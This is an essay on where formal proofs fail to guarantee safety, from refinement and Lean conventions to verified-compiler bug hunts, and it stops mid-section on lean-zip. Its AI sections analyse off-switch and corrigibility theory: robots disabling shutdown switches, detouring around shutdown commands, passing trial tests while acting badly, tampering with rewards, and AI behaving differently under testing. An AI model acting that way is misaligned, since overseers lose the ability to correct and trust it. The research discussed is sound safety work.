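### Secrets that a refinement reveals

Engineers often prove a property of a short abstract specification and then replace it, step by step, with more detailed programs. Each step is a refinement, meaning that the new program does only what the old one permitted. Refinement only removes possible runs, so if no run of the specification opens both doors of an airlock at once, no run of the refined program does either. However, refinement does not always preserve secrecy.

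Let h be a secret bit and v a bit that everyone can see. The first line below is the specification, and the second is a program that refines it:

`v := 0 or v := 1` (either will do)

`v := h`

The specification permits four combinations of h and v, and an observer who sees v = 1 learns nothing about h. The program keeps only the two in which v equals h. The specification permits every run of the program, so the refinement is correct, but now anyone who sees v knows the secret. Keeping h secret requires that for every run there is another that looks the same from outside but has a different h, and a refinement can remove that other run. The proof of secrecy therefore relied on an assumption missing from the specification, that whoever chooses v does so without using h.

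Morgan (2007) uses this pair of programs in *The Shadow Knows* to introduce the refinement paradox. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces the problem to a 1989 paper by Jacob.

Jaeger and Hardin show how a malicious developer could exploit what a specification leaves open. Their specification of a login manager has an operation that returns the list of accounts, in any order. The developer makes it return the list in alphabetical order if the administrator's password, read as a number, is below a guessed value, and in reverse order otherwise. Changing the guess and calling the operation again can halve the range of possible passwords each time, so 40 calls are enough to find one password among 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. The developer can still deliver a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. If the specification requires the result to depend only on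 the set of accounts, the developer can vary the program's running time instead, which the specification does not cover.

Morgan repairs this by tracking what an observer could know. The model includes a "shadow" alongside h, which is the set of values h could have, given everything the observer has seen. After the specification above, the shadow is {0, 1}, and after `v := h` it contains only the actual value. A refinement is legitimate only if the shadow doesn't shrink, so Morgan's rule rejects this one.

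The repair requires assuming a more powerful observer than one might expect. The program `v := h; v := 0` looks safe, since v is always 0 at the end. Suppose a third statement then sets v to an arbitrary value. It overwrites the 0, so a programmer may delete the second statement. The third statement is also allowed to leave v unchanged, which reduces the program to `v := h`. For these everyday simplifications to remain legitimate, the original program must already count as a leak. Morgan therefore has to assume that the observer remembers every value v has ever had and knows which branches the program took.

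Researchers are still working on this problem. In *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, Kammüller (2024) brought Morgan's shadow into the proof assistant Isabelle and worked out conditions for a secure refinement there. For concurrent systems, *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines a refinement as secure if it preserves two conditions that together imply that no forbidden information flows.

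### Circular reasoning between components

Large systems are easier to verify one component at a time. Each component's proof assumes that the others behave properly, so the assumptions can be circular. Whether the conclusion is sound depends on which properties the components guarantee each other.

Take two machines. Machine A sets x to the current value of y at every step, and machine B sets y to the current value of x. Both values start at 0. Consider these promises:

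- **A:** if y always stays 0, x always stays 0.
- **B:** if x always stays 0, y always stays 0.

For these machines, both values stay 0, as induction over time shows. Both are 0 at the start, and if both have been 0 up to some step, each machine copies a 0, so both are 0 at the next step. The circular reasoning is sound here because each machine relies only on what the other has already done.

Now change the promises, keeping the machines as they are:

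- **A:** if y eventually becomes 1, x eventually becomes 1.
- **B:** if x eventually becomes 1, y eventually becomes 1.

Suppose x and y both start at 0. One machine sets x to 1 when it sees that y is 1, and another sets y to 1 when it sees that x is 1. It is then true that x eventually becomes 1 if y does, and that y eventually becomes 1 if x does. But it would be false to conclude that x and y eventually become 1, because each machine waits for the other and both values remain 0 forever. Induction doesn't help here, because "eventually" sets no deadline, so there is no first step at which either machine has failed.

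Even the promises about staying 0 need careful wording. As plain implications, both are true of a run in which x and y jump to 1 together at step 5, because each one's condition is then false. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, describe this as a defect of the obvious way to write such specifications, "E implies M", which they had used in earlier work. That form allows a run in which the system breaks its guarantee M first and the environment breaks the assumption E afterwards. They replaced it with the condition that M must stay true at least one step longer than E. Under this rule, x must still be 0 at step 5 because y was 0 up to step 4, and y must still be 0 because x was.

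So circular reasoning is sound for properties that a run can violate only at a definite moment, provided that each component meets its guarantee for one step longer than the others have met theirs and that the first step is right. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses such an induction for two robot controllers that depend on each other. For guarantees about "eventually", *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) names two remedies: Stark's rule, which requires the dependencies to form no circle, and a later rule by McMillan that permits some circles. Another remedy, used in *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), is to include the time in the guarantee. If A guarantees only that x is 1 one step after y is 1, then proving that x ever becomes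 1 requires finding an earlier step at which y was 1, and tracing back to the start finds none.

A proof checker that uses only sound rules will not accept the faulty conclusion about the two machines. But a team might check only the component proofs by machine and then combine them in a design document. The checker would then miss the invalid step because it is in the document's prose, even though every proof in the project is valid.

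### Conventions and familiar words

Sometimes the premises are fine but the reader misunderstands the theorem. In the proof assistant Lean, every function must return a value for every input, so its designers had to choose values for expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, and subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 50 − 70 is 0.

These conventions cause no contradiction, because theorems that would otherwise be false carry a condition. For example, using (a / b) × b = a requires a proof that b is not zero. But the conventions can make a specification weaker than it looks. Suppose a website operator wants each server to receive at most 100 requests per second and writes this as requests / servers ≤ 100. If all the servers have crashed and 900 requests are waiting, the left side is 900 / 0, which is 0, so the system meets its specification.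 Likewise, if a model computes a vehicle's remaining fuel by subtracting one natural number from another, "the fuel left is at least 0" is a theorem even if the vehicle burns 70 litres from a 50-litre tank.

A valid proof can also mislead a reader who takes a formal term in its everyday sense. Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock in B with the invariant that the two doors are never open together. B requires an invariant to hold only before and after each operation, but a reader may well assume that it always holds. A developer can therefore write an operation that opens the first door, opens the second, waits, and then locks the second, and B will accept it.

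The word "length" misled several programmers. *Let's Prove Leftpad*, by Hillel Wayne, describes a collection of 22 proofs of leftpad, a routine that pads text to a requested width. The specification says that the result is as long as the requested width or the original text, whichever is longer, and that it consists of padding characters followed by the original text. The Lean version computes the amount of padding as the width minus the length of the text. If the text is longer than the width, the subtraction stops at zero and the program adds nothing, so the convention gives what the programmer wants here.

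Luke Plant, a programmer, ran the Java, Haskell, Lean and Rust versions on six texts, padding each text to a width of ten. The table shows how many padding characters each version added.

| Text | Needed to line up | Java | Haskell and Lean | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treble clef | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Å, stored as a letter and a ring | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Egyptian hieroglyph | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Hebrew letter with three marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
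| "résumé", accents stored with the letters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| "résumé", accents stored separately | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All the programs meet their specifications because each measures length the way its language does. Haskell and Lean count code points, the entries in the Unicode list of characters and marks. Java counts 16-bit units, and a clef takes two. The Rust program, as Plant ran it, counted bytes. The programmers could complete the proofs without agreeing on one measure.

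Plant also tried an unproved Swift version written by ChatGPT, which got all six right. This isn't evidence against proofs, because Swift happens to count characters as readers see them, and a Python version that ChatGPT wrote for him had the same faults as the Haskell and Lean ones. Plant says he treated Rust unfairly, since passing in the text differently would have given the same results as Haskell and Lean. The texts were also not a random sample. He left out emoji because many take up two columns on the screen and would have spoiled his own "correct" answers. Even so, his test shows that programs with proofs of the same informal specification can give three different results.

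Wayne replied that the programs also depend on an assumption in the stricter sense, that the result fits into memory. None of them could pad "foo" to a width of 10³⁰⁰.

### Nothing in the output

A proof checker determines only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and in these cases it does, at least for each component. A B tool prints "100% proven" for the machine in which v is both 0 and 1, as it would for a good one. Where the output does differ, the difference can look like an advantage. The strategies that blocked the other robot in the maze had fewer states than the proper ones, and slugs computed them faster. Jaeger and Hardin note that the proofs for a contradictory specification may be a little too easy. Someone who works through them by hand might wonder why, but the user of an automatic solver will see only that it finished quickly.

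## Theorems and proposed guarantees for AI agents

A synthesized controller follows a strategy that a tool fixed in advance. Other theorems concern agents that work out for themselves which action has the best expected result. These theorems depend on assumptions about both the agent's beliefs and its surroundings, and their guarantees can fail in practice if either kind of assumption is false.

### The off-switch game

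Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth U to its owner. The owner knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three options. It can act without asking the owner. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the owner to either allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to benefit the owner.

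Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probabilities. A rational owner allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, and the same holds for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never does worse by deferring to the owner. If it thinks U could be positive or negative, it does strictly better.

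Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, while deferring is worth 6 because the owner stops the action when U is −10.

If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot gets +10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and −10 with probability 0.4 × e, so deferring is worth 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the owner tosses a coin, deferring is worth 1, and the robot does better to disable the switch.

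A robot that is wrongly certain that U = +10 never gains by deferring, because it calculates that acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is the owner's error rate. Even if the owner errs only once in a thousand times, this robot bypasses the switch. If U is really −10, the owner then loses 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse an owner who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

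Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the owner allows the action, and π′ is the rate at which it rises with U. C is the event that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the owner's decisions were unrelated to U. The robot does better by deferring when it is unsure and the owner's choices closely follow U.

Sometimes a robot should not defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely unsure of what its owner wants, because such a robot couldn't pick a useful action to propose.

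The game leaves out other ways of learning about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. Suppose the owner errs one time in ten, which makes deferring worth 5. Suppose also that the robot could disable the switch, look up U in a perfectly reliable source, and then decide, which would be worth 6. The inequality still holds, but it compares deferring only with the other two options in the game.

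### A sign error

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem in standard game theory: nature draws U from a set of possibilities that both players know. This exposes an assumption that is easy to overlook, namely that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens without it. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns from a person what that person values.)

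In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and the robot treats the human's instructions as evidence. But with probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. This leads to the loss of 50 with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the expected value would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the game is not worth playing whatever strategy the human uses.

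Letting the human issue a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty robot can learn from the command which of the two cases it is in, but it calculates that it should carry on in either case.

Carey then supposes that engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the command. The human can now order the safe action, and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. However, if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command isn't available, the faulty robot takes that route and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes even the sound robot shut down, so it produces nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by carrying on works if the detour slightly reduces its reward, but fails if the detour slightly increases it.

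Testing the robot's model may not reveal the fault either. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, check how well it predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying if it predicts badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose software represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts perfectly that the human will order this combined action, so it passes the test and then performs the bad one every time.

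Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the point, so they don't show how likely such faults are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed misspecified models as future work. Carey recommends supplementing their approach with a small shutdown module, ideally a verified one, that would work even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. The proof would then depend on far fewer assumptions, but one of them is that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid the module, which depends on the unverified parts of the system.

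*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that the off-switch result requires a correct reward model, and that the method is not fully reliable if the system treats people as fallible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers problems in which one action switches the agent off, giving a reward of 0 forever, and another tampers with the reward, fixing it permanently at more than twice the best ordinary reward. It proves that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five of the paper's conditions for accepting correction in every such problem.

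The proposed remedy is to give the agent several rewards in strict order of priority, so that it considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out forbidden actions. The agent then has no incentive to trade safety for a better result. The remedy still relies on people specifying the safety rewards correctly, and a sign error in the highest-ranked reward would override all the rewards below it.

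### Agents that are part of their world

The robot in the off-switch game can lose power, but nothing else in the game can change how it calculates. In much of the theory of agents, the environment cannot interfere even that much. It sends the agent observations and receives its actions, but it cannot alter or stop the reasoning in between. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

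*Embedded Agency*, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant began publishing in 2018, describes the problems that arise without this separation. One is that a real agent is smaller than the world it belongs to, so it can't hold a complete description of that world among its hypotheses. But the usual theorems about learning from evidence assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

A coin example shows why this matters. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent believes that it lands heads either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, and gives both hypotheses equal odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 tosses, an ordinary result such as 210 heads and 190 tails would leave the agent believing at odds of more than 3,000 to 1 that the coin favours heads. A later run of tails can make it just as sure of the opposite.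 So a robot can start out properly uncertain, update without error, and still end up like the robot that was certain that U = +10.

Another difficulty is that the agent's own choice is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and has to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs of what would follow from each choice and takes the bill with the better proven result. If the agent proved both "if I take the five, I get 5" and "if I take the ten, I get 0", it would take the five. Both statements would then be true, the second because an implication with a false condition is true. The agent can work this out, so it can prove that the pair is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches long enough can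 therefore find the proof and take the five.

Every step is valid. The mistake is treating the agent's own action as a free input, which is harmless when the agent's program isn't part of the problem. Demski and Garrabrant offer such cases as evidence of confusion in the theory of agents, not as predictions about any particular machine. The cases matter here because a theorem about an agent outside its world doesn't automatically apply to a program on a computer that the program itself can affect.

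### Shields

Researchers can also guarantee something about an agent without a theory of how it reasons. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some errors may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposes a filter, called a shield, that either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice before it takes effect.

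To build a shield, engineers write a safety specification and a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. A program removes every state that violates the specification, then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action might lead to a removed state, until there are no more to remove. From any remaining state, some action is certain to lead to another remaining state. The shield permits only such actions, so by induction the system stays safe forever if it starts in a remaining state. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

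For example, a cart must not cross a line. Each second, it can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per second or keep it the same, and it then travels at the resulting speed for one second. Braking from speed v takes (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres, so the shield must keep the cart at least that far from the line. If the cart is 10 metres away and moving at 4 metres per second, the shield blocks it from speeding up to 5, because it would then have 5 metres left and need 10 to brake. The shield allows it to stay at 4, because it would then have 6 metres left and need exactly 6.

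Suppose that on a wet floor the brakes slow the cart by only half a metre per second each second. From 4 metres per second, the cart now travels 3.5 + 3 + 2.5 + … + 0.5 = 14 metres before it stops, but it has only 6 metres. It crosses the line even though the shield is in place and the proof is still valid. Learning makes this more likely, because an agent rewarded for speed will learn to drive as close to the limit as the shield allows, while a cautious driver might have left enough room by accident.

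An agent can also learn the model of its surroundings from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that engineers can analyse formally, and cites research in which the simplified model's error can be measured. That would help with the wet floor if the data included one. But after reviewing 163 works, Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that good predictions alone don't establish safety. Faults in sensing, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. A model that is right about 99.9 percent of the floor may also be wrong about the patch where the cart has to stop.

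### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes guarantees of this general kind for powerful AI systems. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three components and allows the AI itself to remain a black box. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect everything around it, so it is an environment model in the sense used so far. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Relative to the world model, a verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

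The paper brings together several earlier plans. One of them, *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, starts with hardware. Sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs that they behave as specified, and would erase their secret keys if anyone tampered with the hardware. Engineers would then build larger systems from these parts, and use the proofs about the parts to prove how the larger systems behave. AI could also write ordinary programs, with proofs, to replace neural networks.

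Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. At level 4, somebody has proved that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They expect real systems to mix levels, for example by using strict models of sensors and looser models of social life.

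Dalrymple and colleagues begin by arguing that testing is weak. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently in use. They draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas the rate is now below 0.4 percent per decade, which they credit to better theory.

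They expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model, and give several answers. A world model can include its own uncertainty. It can list a range of things a person might do, all of which the proof must cover, rather than predict which one the person will do. Any approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An AI would also have to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such AIs are possible, good enough world models must be possible too.

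The last answer is the weakest. An AI with a harmful plan needs to predict only what matters to that plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also be unreadable to human auditors. The argument about writing beliefs down is much better, though people can only write down the assumptions they notice.

A footnote in the paper shows how model error would enter a guarantee. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If the AI is provably safe relative to the model, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

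(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and one decision per second, this falls to 37 percent after 1,000 steps, or less than 17 minutes. Guaranteeing 99 percent over the same period requires an ε of about 0.00001, and even that guarantees only 42 percent over a full day. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the formula can't show that. People also have to estimate ε from observation because it can't be obtained from a proof, so the guarantee still depends on testing.

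### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the most detailed published criticism. Dickson points out that engineers have no proofs of this kind for any physical system in use, although such proofs would be very valuable even without AI. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to rule out certain faults inside the landing software, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof of the software would leave the other 80 percent.

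His main example is DNA. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. One would also have to know the body's starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected that the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

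A comment published with Dickson's essay replies that this attacks a plan nobody proposed, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of those pathogens without simulating anybody. But their paper also proposes an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound. Dickson's objection is strong against that proposal but barely applies to the list. However, the list can't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

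Martinez Suñe also objected to Dickson's claim in the essay that the plan's advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of 0 percent. The specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the verifier can prove a bound on it. This corrects Dickson's description of the plan, but Dickson's main argument still holds, because a proved bound of one in a million depends on the world model as much as a proved bound of zero.

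The exchange continued under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the proposal's supporters. According to the post, the approach is meant for AI systems capable enough that talking to them directly might no longer be safe, because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology that errs on the side of caution. Another found it "risible" to claim that such models could be feasible without being vacuous.

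This is the main point of disagreement, and it is narrower than whether mathematics applies to the world. An exact prediction would need Dickson's simulations, but a safety proof can use a model that allows more than can really happen, as the later ACAS X proofs do with the other aircraft's manoeuvres. This works because aircraft acceleration has limits that engineers can measure, and safe advice still exists when the model allows any acceleration within those limits.

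The same approach is harder to apply to someone reading a chatbot's answer. A model in which any text might lead the reader to do anything is sound, but under that model no answer is safe. To prove anything useful, the modeller has to exclude some reactions, and nobody knows of a limit on human reactions comparable to the limit on an aircraft's acceleration.

The proposals in Dalrymple and colleagues differ greatly in this respect:

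| Task | What the world model has to describe |
|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Refusing to make listed pathogens | The list and the synthesis machine |
| Driving a car | Other road users, weather, sensors, people's preferences |
| Judging whether any DNA sequence is harmful | How molecular structure relates to disease |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate's response to every intervention considered |

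For the first two tasks, engineers have the system's inputs in digital form and can account for all of them. Physics limits much of what can happen on a road, but not what a pedestrian will decide to do. For the last two, building the world model would itself be a scientific achievement, and harder than writing the proof.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas for which figures are public is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director was David Dalrymple (known as davidad), the proposal's lead author. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could control physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and that successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

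The programme has changed course twice. ARIA first stopped the part devoted to training specialised AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview on ARIA's website, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

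Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, under which £18 million moves from machine learning to tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and emphasises making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's more recent *Funded projects* page, some of the theory projects are closed and others are active, and ARIA accepts applications for cybersecurity funding on a rolling basis.

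In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A firewall is close to the top of the table above. Its input is a sequence of bytes, and a model can cover every possible sequence. The proof can leave out human psychology and the weather, but it still depends on the hardware and on a specification of what the firewall should block. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay sympathetic to this sort of work, cautions that verifying one module still leaves many vulnerabilities in the system around it.

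ARIA doesn't give the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for its new focus, so the change isn't evidence that Dickson was right. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. For now, the programme is working where Dickson's objections are weakest, and it hasn't tested the harder claim. Even Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though he argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself.

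### Who checks the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues have a good way to check the proof itself. An AI can search for a proof that no human could follow, and a checker with a few hundred lines of code can confirm it, so people need to understand only the checker. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) likewise accepts AI's help in producing formal evidence if others can inspect it independently.

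No comparable checker exists for the world model. At level 3, human experts are supposed to audit all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of it as readable programs. But even seL4's main theorem took an expert about a week to understand. A model of a power grid with its customers, weather and markets could be far longer, and the auditors would have to look for omissions as well as errors.

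Ammann treats this as a research problem. The programme plans to develop tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and to check during operation whether observations still agree with the model. She lists as an open question how far AI systems will remain reliable enough to help with this work. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof from an unreliable AI, but it will accept a valid proof based on a world model from which the AI has omitted the wet floor.

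## Bug hunts in formally verified software

To look for what the makers of an ordinary verified program left out, people can run the program and try to make it fail. Several groups have done this since 2011, and all of them found faults. Most of the faults were in unverified code, and others were in the specifications, models and tools that the proofs relied on.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

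In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues described three years of testing compilers with Csmith, their generator of random C programs. In each test, Csmith generates a program, several compilers translate it, and each translation prints a checksum of the program's variables. If one checksum differs from the rest, the compiler that produced that translation is probably at fault.

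Csmith tests C compilers by comparing their outputs on random programs, which works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as signed integer overflow, and lets the compiler choose in 52 other cases. Csmith has to avoid undefined behaviour and make sure that a program's result never depends on the compiler's choices. Most of its complexity comes from the analysis needed to do this.

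Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Version 1.6 for PowerPC processors mistranslated this line:

`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the result should be 1. CompCert's translation returned 0, which is the result of comparing the numbers as unsigned 32-bit integers, where −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's front end, which had not been proved correct. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types.

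Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for a distance in memory. The field can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432 in it. The model set no limit on the field because CompCert's developers assumed, correctly, that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject numbers that didn't fit.

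Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes after about six CPU-years of testing. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested for which Csmith couldn't produce a mistranslated program. This is unusually direct evidence that proofs prevent faults, because Csmith is designed to test this part of a compiler and found bugs there in all the others. However, Csmith generated no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, so the result doesn't cover programs that use them. The result also applies to CompCert as it was fifteen years ago.

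### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages, often so that a service keeps running when one machine fails. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the systems with a tool that made the network and disk misbehave in ways that operating systems allow. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

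A search lasting more than eight months found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, but it found 16 elsewhere. Eleven concerned the shim layer, which connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three were in verification tools.

One of the shim bugs was in how Verdi's server received requests from clients. The requests came over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but doesn't mark where one request ends and the next begins. The server read the bytes with the operating system's `recv` function, which returns whatever has arrived so far, but the programmers assumed that one call would return one whole request. If the network delivered a request in two pieces, the server tried to decode the first piece on its own, failed and crashed. The fix is to store the pieces until the request is complete. The proof about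 Verdi's protocol was unaffected, because it started from requests that had already been received and decoded.

A bug in Chapar took more steps. Chapar stores values under names called keys, and keeps copies on several servers. It is supposed to guarantee causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. The servers send each other updates over UDP, which can lose a packet or deliver it twice. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case with three clients, each using a different server:

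| Step | Event | "key" on C's server afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client A sets "key" to "NA" | NA |
| 2 | Client A sets "key" to "Request" | Request |
| 3 | Client B reads "Request" and sets "key-effect" to "Reply" | Request |
| 4 | The network delivers the packet from step 1 again | NA |
| 5 | Client C reads "key-effect" and gets "Reply" | NA |
| 6 | Client C reads "key" and gets "NA" | NA |

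Client C sees the reply but not the request that caused it. Before applying an update, a Chapar server checks that it has applied all the updates the new one depends on. The repeated packet passes this check because the updates it depends on were applied long ago, and its old value then overwrites the newer one. The algorithm Chapar implements was designed for a reliable network. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed as long as the communication properties written into their formal semantics hold, but the code that sent the packets didn't satisfy those properties.

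One of the eleven shim-layer bugs crashed code that came from a verified source. When a Verdi server had been offline, a proved function listed the log entries the server had missed. The function called itself once for each entry, and each call used some of the stack, a limited area of memory. If the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leading server ran out of stack and crashed. The recovering server could then crash the others one after another. Verdi's proof didn't cover the stack's limit, just as the leftpad proofs didn't require the padded text to fit into memory.

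Both specification bugs would let a faulty program pass verification. IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests, as it should, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the property they had proved as not covering repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, an example program was meant to check that the photo was there whenever a post said "Uploaded". Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty, and it ran this check only when the post said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

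The worst of the tool bugs made a failed check look like a successful one. IronFleet's build tool checked the verifier's output for errors. If the prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual count of errors followed by a message about the crash, but the build tool stopped reading after the count, so it would accept any program, even one that asserted something false. Users could easily run into this because the IronFleet download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which kept the prover from starting. The bug was not in the parts of the verifier that reason about proofs.

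### lean-zip

Csmith and the distributed systems study tested software whose proofs people had written. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in the language of the proof assistant Lean, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, can be put as follows, for every compression level:

size(data) < 1,073,741,824 bytes ⇒ decompress(compress(data)) = data

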